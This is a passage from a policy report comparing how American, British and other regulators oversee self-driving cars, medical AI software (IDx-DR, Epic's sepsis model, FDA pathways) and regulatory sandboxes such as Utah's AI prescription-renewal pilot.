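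The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to prepare a safety case but keep self-certification. NHTSA would have a document to examine after a crash, and developers would find it harder to begin without considering how their systems might fail. Uber could still have written a poor safety case under this requirement. The bill would also raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and restrict states' power to set their own rules for driving systems. A House subcommittee took it up early in 2026, but the limit was still 2,500 when NHTSA exempted Zoox at the end of July. An earlier SELF DRIVE Act passed the House in 2017 but not the Senate.

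Meanwhile, NHTSA is rewriting the old standards for vehicles without human controls. It has proposed changes to the rules on gear displays, wipers, defrosters, tyre labels and brakes, and has announced that it will propose more. NHTSA notes that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes. That would remove a pointless obstacle, but also the conditions attached to exemptions, including Zoox's duty to report bad stops. If the old standards change before the new ones exist, cars without steering wheels will enter the market as freely as the software does now, and NHTSA will have less control over them than it has today. It would be sensible to move the reporting duties into a general rule first, and NHTSA is already drafting one for crashes.

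### Britain's authorisation law

Britain decided who approves driving software before allowing its widespread use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it. A named company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and a service with no responsible person on board needs a licensed operator. The person in the driver's seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself. A company can still sell driver assistance without authorisation, but the human driver remains responsible.

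The Act requires safety principles under which authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, which RAND and Waymo both used for comparison, because a careful and competent driver is not drunk or distracted. It is also harder to measure, because police crash records cover all drivers and nobody knows how many miles the careful and competent ones drive.

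Parliament therefore set a level of safety but no test for it, and left ministers to write the detailed principles. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots under permits from 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. By 2026, Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix for more than five years. British regulators can use the American crash data to write their test, as drug regulators elsewhere used evidence from countries that had allowed thalidomide. However, data from wide, dry American roads will be of limited help in London.

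The Act also addresses a weakness that Cruise exposed. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false or misleading information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Regulators can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. American authorities eventually penalised Cruise under its reporting duties and general criminal law, but the fines totalled about $2 million, too little to worry a company spending that much every day.

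## Medical software: strict on paper, with several ways in

A company can put driving software on American roads without asking a federal agency, but it normally needs the FDA's permission to sell software that counts as a medical device. The official default for a new kind of device is full approval, which requires the company's own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Hardly any AI products go through full approval. Most reach the market by routes that require less evidence, and on some routes the FDA sees no evidence at all.

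### The default and the ways round it

Congress created three classes of medical device in 1976. A class I device, such as the letter chart on an optician's wall, must meet only general controls, such as registration and labelling rules. A class II device, such as a camera that photographs the back of the eye, may also have to meet special controls written for its type. A class III device needs premarket approval, which usually requires the company to run clinical trials.

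A new type of device automatically goes into class III, the strictest class, "regardless of the level of risk" it poses, as Tyler notes in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on De Novo Process*. A fairly harmless device of a new kind therefore starts in the same class as a new type of heart valve, while a riskier device can avoid class III if it resembles an older one.

The most common route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The company compares its product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and may sell the product if the FDA finds the two "substantially equivalent". The FDA often asks for performance data but less often for a clinical trial. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device, so small differences can accumulate between an AI product and the last device that anybody tested thoroughly. In a 2023 study in *The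 Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter and colleagues traced these chains of predicates and found that more than a third of cleared AI devices originated from devices without AI.

A company with no predicate can use the De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997. FDA's *De Novo request under 21 U.S.C. 513(f)(2)(i)* explains that full approval would waste the agency's and the industry's resources on devices that lighter controls could make safe. At first a company had to file a 510(k) application and wait for the FDA to reject it. Since 2012 it has been able to apply directly, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*. When the FDA grants a request, it puts the device in class I or II, writes any special controls, and lets later companies use the device as a predicate, which partly closes the standards gap for that kind of product.

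In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a device. This exclusion covers billing programs, many electronic patient records, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises doctors. Decision support has to meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews:

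- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that meets all four falls under default-permit, and the FDA cannot recall it as a device. The FDA can also use enforcement discretion for software that is legally a device, and it can end that leniency without asking Congress.

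| Route | What the company must do | Evidence the FDA sees before use |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Prove the device safe and effective | A full file, usually with clinical trials |
| De Novo | Show that lighter controls are enough | Tests of the device, often with a clinical study |
| 510(k) | Show equivalence to a predicate | A comparison, sometimes with clinical data |
| Statutory exclusion | Judge for itself that the software qualifies | None |
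| Enforcement discretion | Stay within the FDA's announced policy | Usually none |

### IDx-DR and the companies that followed

More than 24,000 Americans a year lose some or all of their sight to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors can usually prevent the loss if they find the damage early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams. IDx, a company in Iowa, designed its IDx-DR software for ordinary doctors' offices. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see a specialist, without an eye doctor looking at the pictures first.

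No comparable device was on sale, so IDx had no predicate. It paid for a trial and took the FDA's advice on the design. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took better and wider images of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without knowing the software's results. An outside firm locked the software and denied IDx access to it until the trial ended, so the company could not adjust it.

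The trial measured sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears).

| | Target set beforehand | Level the statistical test had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |

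Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system beat both targets. Its estimated sensitivity was above the 85 percent target, but the confidence interval extends below it. The software missed 25 of the 198 people who had the disease, but caught all 16 with the most advanced form. Eye specialists doing a standard examination did worse in earlier studies, finding between 33 and 73 percent of cases as defined by the same grading system. Many of IDx-DR's intended patients would otherwise have had no examination.

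The trial also showed why the test setting matters. In the laboratory, an almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent. Sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because the Wisconsin experts could see more of the retina than the software's images showed, and probably partly because the photography was less skilled. A regulator with only the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 percent of cases instead of about 13 percent.

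The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, 89 days after receiving the request, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The agency also created a new class II category, retinal diagnostic software, with special controls that closely follow the IDx trial. Under the text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, later companies must measure sensitivity and specificity under expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals, study how results vary with the operator and camera, and test their training programmes. The controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, leaving the FDA to judge whether the results are good enough.

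The second company, Eyenuk, designed its trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. By the time Eyenuk applied, it could use IDx-DR as the predicate for its own system, EyeArt, so it filed a 510(k) instead. This supposedly easier route took longer, from 13 March to 3 August 2020, according to the FDA's record. Eyenuk still submitted trial results from 655 people, whose images the same Wisconsin centre had graded.

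A third company, AEYE Health, used a similar design but different targets, 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the company's main study even the lower ends of the confidence intervals exceeded these targets. That was a harder test than IDx had to pass. IDx's trial therefore gave later companies a method to follow, but the targets remained negotiable.

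Authorisation did not guarantee that many patients would benefit. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE, estimate that the two earlier systems account for less than 0.1 percent of American screenings. They blame practical problems, such as the need to dilate the pupils of about a quarter of patients. AEYE is a competitor and has reason to stress such faults, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the FDA's review was not the main thing keeping these systems from patients.

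### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs and kills quickly if untreated. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from the patient's electronic record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and the FDA did not review it first.

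Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan and his colleagues tested the model on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent, yet it produced alerts in 6,971 stays, about 840 of which involved sepsis. Doctors had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The other 183 had not received them in time, and they amounted to roughly one in every 38 patients the model flagged.

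The model's overall area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model developed this way can score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, when a warning is of little use.

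Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but thought that definition meant little to hospitals or patients. Later evidence supports him. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with more than 900,000 cases and arrives at 0.65. If Epic had been required to test the model against an independent definition of sepsis, as IDx had to test its software against the Wisconsin experts, it would probably have found the problem before hospitals started using the model.

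Nobody knows how many patients the model harmed, if any. A patient it missed was no worse off than without the software, unless staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance. The more certain drawback was the time nurses and doctors spent on thousands of false alarms.

General use eventually led to a better product. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original in the same hospitals. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied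 another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff.

Even the 60 percent figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42 percent of the total. A warning could not have given them much extra time, but a hospital buying the software should know that the figure excludes them.

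By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Four years after the Michigan study, nobody with the power to withdraw the original model had done so. The FDA had said in September 2022 that it considered software that warns of sepsis a device, but hospitals kept using Epic's. In April 2024 the agency authorised a sepsis test from Prenosis, a much smaller company, through the De Novo route, which required Prenosis to submit evidence, though Epic had entered the same market without submitting any.

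### What is known about cleared AI devices

FDA review does not always involve a trial like IDx's. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. Only 22 of the 521 had a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA data they never published, but hospitals could not check those data before buying.

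Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that, of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This suggests that more testing beforehand would have caught some of the faults. But a software recall is often just a corrective update, so an early recall can also mean that the company was monitoring its product and fixed it quickly. A lack of recalls also doesn't show that software is safe, since the Epic model was never recalled.

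### Pre-Cert: judging the company instead of the product

The FDA recognised in 2017 that its rules, designed for hardware, were a poor fit for software that changes every few weeks. Its Pre-Cert pilot tested an approach in which the FDA would assess whether a company had a sound culture of quality, give its products a shorter review, and rely on the company to monitor them in use.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives several legal reasons. The agency could not require participants to provide anything existing law did not already require. It had only nine participants, because sending identical questions to ten or more would have required clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It also had to use the De Novo route, which left it with few products to study. Any special controls it wrote that way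 would have applied to every later equivalent device, including those from companies it had never assessed. The FDA concluded that it needed a new law.

The pilot also had a problem that legislation would not solve. When FDA reviewers received short summaries of a company's assessment instead of the usual software documents, the summaries raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or the full details. A well-run company can also make a bad product. An inspection of Epic's programming practices might have found nothing wrong, because the sepsis model's weakness was in how Epic defined sepsis.

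### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has had more success approving product changes in advance. In 2018 IDx submitted a protocol that set out how large a software change would require a new 510(k) application. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to go further and approve predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results a new version must achieve. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

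In June 2026 the FDA (2026) placed in class II a type of machine learning software that takes measurements from medical scans, and the name of this device type includes such a plan. The agency sees the plan and the evidence for the first version, but the company generally keeps the test results for later versions in its own files, where inspectors can ask for them. This works well when a company retrains the same software on more images and tests it against the same experts. It works much less well for a product built on a general-purpose model, because replacing that model can change the product's behaviour in ways that nobody listed in advance.

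### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policies on decision support and wellness products. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the previous decision support guidance, from 2022, thought the FDA had added restrictions that Congress never wrote. These critics included the chairman of the Senate health committee.

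Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, was a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". The software's maker therefore initially decides whether its own product needs review, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA its decision.

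The agency also dropped its statement that software for time-critical decisions is a device. It had rejected a petition against its stricter positions as recently as January 2025, according to the National Law Review. Software that predicts an imminent event is still a regulated device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, but software may estimate long-term heart risk from weight, smoking history and blood tests without review. By that reasoning, a sepsis alarm should still need authorisation, though companies can now argue otherwise more easily.

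The exclusion relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. That is reasonable when a program applies a published formula the doctor can check, but less so for a language model, whose written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A busy doctor may also stop checking a program that is usually right, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road.

The wellness policy raises a similar problem without a doctor present. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will no longer focus its oversight on wellness products that measure things like blood glucose or blood pressure. Six months earlier, the agency had sent the fitness-band maker WHOOP a warning letter for offering blood pressure readings without authorisation. The statute had not changed in between. Makers of wellness products must not claim that they diagnose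 or treat disease, but they need not show the FDA how accurate the readings are, and a customer with high blood pressure may still act on a wrong one.

The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The guidance was not binding, but companies whose software still needs review lost one of the few general descriptions of what evidence to collect.

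### TEMPO: use first, authorisation later

The FDA's newest route, a pilot called TEMPO, is a form of conditional entry. It began taking applications in January 2026 and covers digital devices for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A company in the pilot can supply its device before authorisation, but only for care under ACCESS, a Medicare programme that began in July 2026 and links payment to patients' results. The law firm Hogan Lovells titled its analysis *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*.

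In its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA expects to choose about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas of care. Their devices must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients, and clinicians must supervise the treatment. The FDA asks applicants for evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan for collecting data, and interim reports, perhaps every six months. It expects them to use the data to apply for authorisation later.

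TEMPO is better designed for learning than the FAA's early drone exemptions, because the FDA considers the plan for collecting data when it chooses participants. It also avoids one of Pre-Cert's difficulties, because the FDA can promise not to enforce a rule against one company without creating a category that the company's competitors can enter.

The evidence could still be weak. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but not for a comparison group. As with drugs tested without controls, a device that does nothing could appear to work, because people often join a programme when their blood pressure or depression is unusually bad and likely to improve anyway. Companies may also ask the FDA not to enforce the rules on informed consent and ethical review. Waiving consent may be defensible for a low-risk app, but patients ought to know that they are using an unauthorised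 device whose benefits the FDA has yet to confirm.

### Chatbots for mental health

Whether generative AI for mental health counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company claims. Software sold to treat depression is a device and needs authorisation. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a device, even if many people talk to it about their depression, because its developer does not offer it as a treatment. When the FDA's advisers discussed the subject in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

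The distinction discourages the companies most willing to collect evidence. Woebot Health, which had spent years studying its therapy chatbot, closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements and said the agency had not yet worked out how to handle large language models. Woebot's users could still turn to general chatbots that nobody had tested as therapy.

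Generative chatbots can be tested in randomised trials. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of one, Therabot, with 210 adults. People who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, and those with depression reported an average 51 percent fall in symptoms. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and because the comparison group was a waiting list, the trial could not show whether the chatbot works better than another sympathetic listener. It was also far too small to measure rare harms such as suicide.

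TEMPO could allow supervised use of a product like this, since its four areas include depression and anxiety. But the pilot excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, which may rule the product out, because any chatbot for depressed people will eventually have a suicidal user. Therapy chatbots would then be excluded from the most closely supervised route, while depressed people could still use a general chatbot with no clinician involved.

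## Regulatory sandboxes: time-limited exemptions in exchange for supervision and data

The FDA's TEMPO pilot relaxes rules for a few kinds of medical device in return for data, and NHTSA's exemption for Zoox does something similar for one vehicle. Most regulatory sandboxes are broader, and governments set them up before knowing which products they will cover. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since introduced one for finance.

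### From application to exit

A firm applies by describing its product, the rule that blocks it and the test it wants to run. The regulator then chooses among the applicants. The FCA asks whether the idea is new, whether customers would benefit, and whether the firm needs a sandbox. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms ran a test.

Next, the regulator relaxes a rule. The FCA can grant a restricted licence, waive one of its own rules or promise in writing not to take enforcement action, but it cannot waive an Act of Parliament. In return, the firm agrees to limit the number of customers it serves and the length of the test, which is often about six months. It also agrees to safeguards. For example, firms that moved customers' money through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. The firm reports to the FCA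 during the test and must have a plan for closing down without harming its customers.

A sandbox test can end in closure, a full licence or a change in the rules. About nine in ten of the firms that finished testing in the FCA's first group went on towards a wider launch, generally under existing types of licence. A firm whose product fits none of these, as is often the case for AI companies, finds it harder to leave the sandbox because someone must first write a new rule.

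### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for an AI company in any industry. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* names two early participants: ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, has been far more controversial. Since January 2026 Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew prescriptions, work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

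The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in the title. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a Utah resident's prescription. The division also relaxed several telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctors who serve only as the named prescriber on these renewals are protected from discipline for doing so.

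Utah can suspend only its own law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which it could reverse without Utah's agreement.

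A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and other medicines, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

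Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10 percent of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Utah corrected this in its next such agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to agree with doctors on more than 98 percent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

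Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state. However, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but the right to sue is less useful to patients while it is unclear how a court would apply it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, notes that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm.

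### What the doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. In April it called for an immediate suspension. Its members argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that a patient who keeps renewing a prescription without an assessment could spend years on the wrong treatment.

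The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors still approved every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. The doctors' approval was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it did not address phase three, the board's main worry. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had similarly told Fortune (2026) in January that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

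The main dispute is whether to require access to patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows what a patient collected from the pharmacy, but it does not reliably show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) decides against the requirement. It argues that ordinary care is often no better informed, since pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval and covering doctors often approve requests with little individual review. The requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, because by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

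The memo concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist usually talks to the patient in person, and past records are most useful for long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals treat. As a compromise, the state had Doctronic recommend that patients share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why any of them declined.

One of the memo's arguments for this compromise is weak. It relies on the drug list leaving out medicines that need routine laboratory tests, but the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, the standard thyroid drug. The memo itself gives kidney tests for people on metformin and thyroid tests as examples of useful monitoring. The state also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder attributes only about 30 percent of that problem to difficulty in getting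 a prescription, and his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help.

The critics improved the pilot. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on the list, and the memo proposed removing flecainide, which controls irregular heartbeats. Flecainide was one of the two drugs that the 1989 trial found to raise the death rate after a heart attack. The memo also called for questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for current laboratory results. In a private review before launch, the state's chosen experts had removed some risky medicines but left flecainide on the list. The outside critics found the hazard by reading the published list, without patient data.

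### Utah's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one of the two supported the AI in 97 percent of cases. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent, and doctors considered about a third of those decisions too cautious.

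The 97 percent figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could raise the score but never lower it. On either figure, Doctronic would have failed the 98 percent test that Utah set for Legion, although the state may calculate Legion's rate differently. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. A better defence, from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, is that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

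Agreement is also a poor measure of safety if the doctor and the AI are missing the same facts. The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, both could approve the drug and the case would count as a success. The American College of Physicians argued more broadly, in a letter to the medical board, that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

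About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and it rated none of those it reported above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, which covers only 250 patients. Utah has so far tested the AI only with doctors checking its work, so it has learned little about software that prescribes alone.

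### The British evidence measures investment

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche, 2024) is the best quantitative study of a regulatory sandbox, the FCA's. The FCA admitted firms in groups at different times, which made it possible to compare firms that had entered with similar firms that had not, before and after each group's entry. This is more convincing than comparing sandbox firms with the whole industry, which would mostly show that the FCA picks promising firms.

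Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 percent and its probability of raising any by about 50 percent. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The gains were larger for small and young firms, about which investors know least. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox reduced both investors' uncertainty about the firms and the cost of dealing with regulation. But the FCA chose which firms entered, so some of the effect could come from qualities that it noticed but that are missing from the data.

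The study measures investment, not safety. A company can attract investment and survive even if its customers lose money, and investors may treat entry into the sandbox as a sign of official approval that the regulator did not intend. The results are a good reason to expect a sandbox to help young companies, but they don't show whether Utah should let software renew prescriptions. Financial harm is also easier to undo than medical harm such as a stroke, because a firm can refund a lost payment.

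### Europe, Texas and the proposed federal sandbox

Newer AI sandboxes differ mainly in how long they last, who can block an application and what participants must disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one, originally by August 2026 and now by August 2027. Texas created its programme in a law that took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a US federal version, the SANDBOX bill, in September 2025.

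| | Length | Who may refuse | What they must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (Doctronic) | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 | The AI office, in consultation with the licensing division | Monthly data, complaints and known harm, and a final report |
| EU AI Act | Whatever the project needs, with extensions | The national authority | An exit report on each project, and a public annual report by the authority |
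| Texas | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | The state technology department, or the agency responsible for the rule | Quarterly data on performance, risks and feedback; the department reports yearly to the legislature |
| SANDBOX bill | Two years, renewable to a total of ten | The agency responsible, but the White House science office can overrule it | Harmful incidents within 72 hours; yearly reports to Congress |

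The European version is the least like an exemption. A company in it still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, but it gets help in working out how. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. This is useful when the law exists but the technical tests do not. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and has published compliance guides based on the work. Companies in most other EU countries will have to wait longer for this help.

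Texas offers true waivers, but only with the consent of the agency whose rule is involved, and not from its bans on certain uses of AI, such as systems meant to encourage self-harm. The Cruz bill weakens the consent requirement in two ways. If an agency does not answer within 90 days, the bill treats it as having no objection. Congress abolished a similar system of approval by silence for drugs in 1962. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has far fewer experts on aircraft or medicines than the agencies that regulate them. The bill's duty to report harm within 72 hours is better than anything in the Texas law, but it does little to make up for letting generalists overrule specialists.

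### Selection, small samples and permanence

Critics object that sandboxes favour the firms they admit. The British results support this objection, since capital raised by a sandbox firm might otherwise have gone to a competitor. Utah's agreement with Doctronic states that it is not an endorsement and forbids the company to mention it in advertising without permission. Yet the state announced it in a news release headed *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic has since talked to regulators in Arizona. The advantage is smaller if other firms can follow quickly. Utah admitted Legion within months and has about 40 more proposals to consider. The evidence from a sandbox may also be unrepresentative, because a company that volunteers for supervision may be more careful than those that come later.

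Small samples are a more serious problem. Suppose a system causes serious harm in one patient out of every 1,000. The chance of seeing no such case among Doctronic's first 250 patients is 78 percent, and among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases it is still 29 percent. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, the state would need about 30,000 patients without a single case. If a million people used the system, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean serious harm to 100 of them.

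In economic models of capped experiments, a limit on numbers still keeps the damage from a bad product small, which is its main purpose. But it is a mistake to treat a clean record at that size as proof of safety at a larger scale. Utah partly makes this mistake in its third phase, which cuts review to 5–10 percent of renewals just as the number of patients becomes large enough to reveal rare harms. Checking every patient's later hospital visits would be more useful than having doctors reread a sample of conversations.

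There is also some evidence that temporary exemptions expand. In April, Utah assured the medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. In October, it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can write a patient's first acne prescription, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This did not break the state's assurance, since the pilot involved a different company and agreement. But the three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Mello had warned about this kind of expansion, in which officials accept one use of AI and soon find they have accepted many.

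Doctronic's first 12-month term began when the parties signed in October 2025, more than two months before the January launch. A short term limits the state's commitment but leaves officials little time to learn before they must either extend it or cut off patients who have come to rely on the service. The state is considering permanent arrangements, including supervision by a doctor, evidence from clinical trials, and a licence for AI that would follow a monitored "digital residency". Until it adopts one, repeated exemptions are the easiest option. Automatic expiry helps only if renewal requires new evidence, and the Cruz bill's ten years would span many generations of AI models.

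### What a sandbox has to publish

Utah plans to publish its results so that other states and federal regulators can use them, according to Medical Economics (2026). To help someone write a safety standard, the publication would need to include:

- the selection criteria and the number of applicants refused, so that readers can judge how typical the participants are
- the pass mark for each stage, set before the test begins
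- the number of patients and renewals for each drug and each version of the software, since a percentage alone does not show how much evidence is behind it
- who reviewed the decisions, what information they had, and how they resolved each disagreement
- what happened to patients afterwards, compared with similar patients who renewed in the usual way
- failures and near misses, including successful attempts to trick the system

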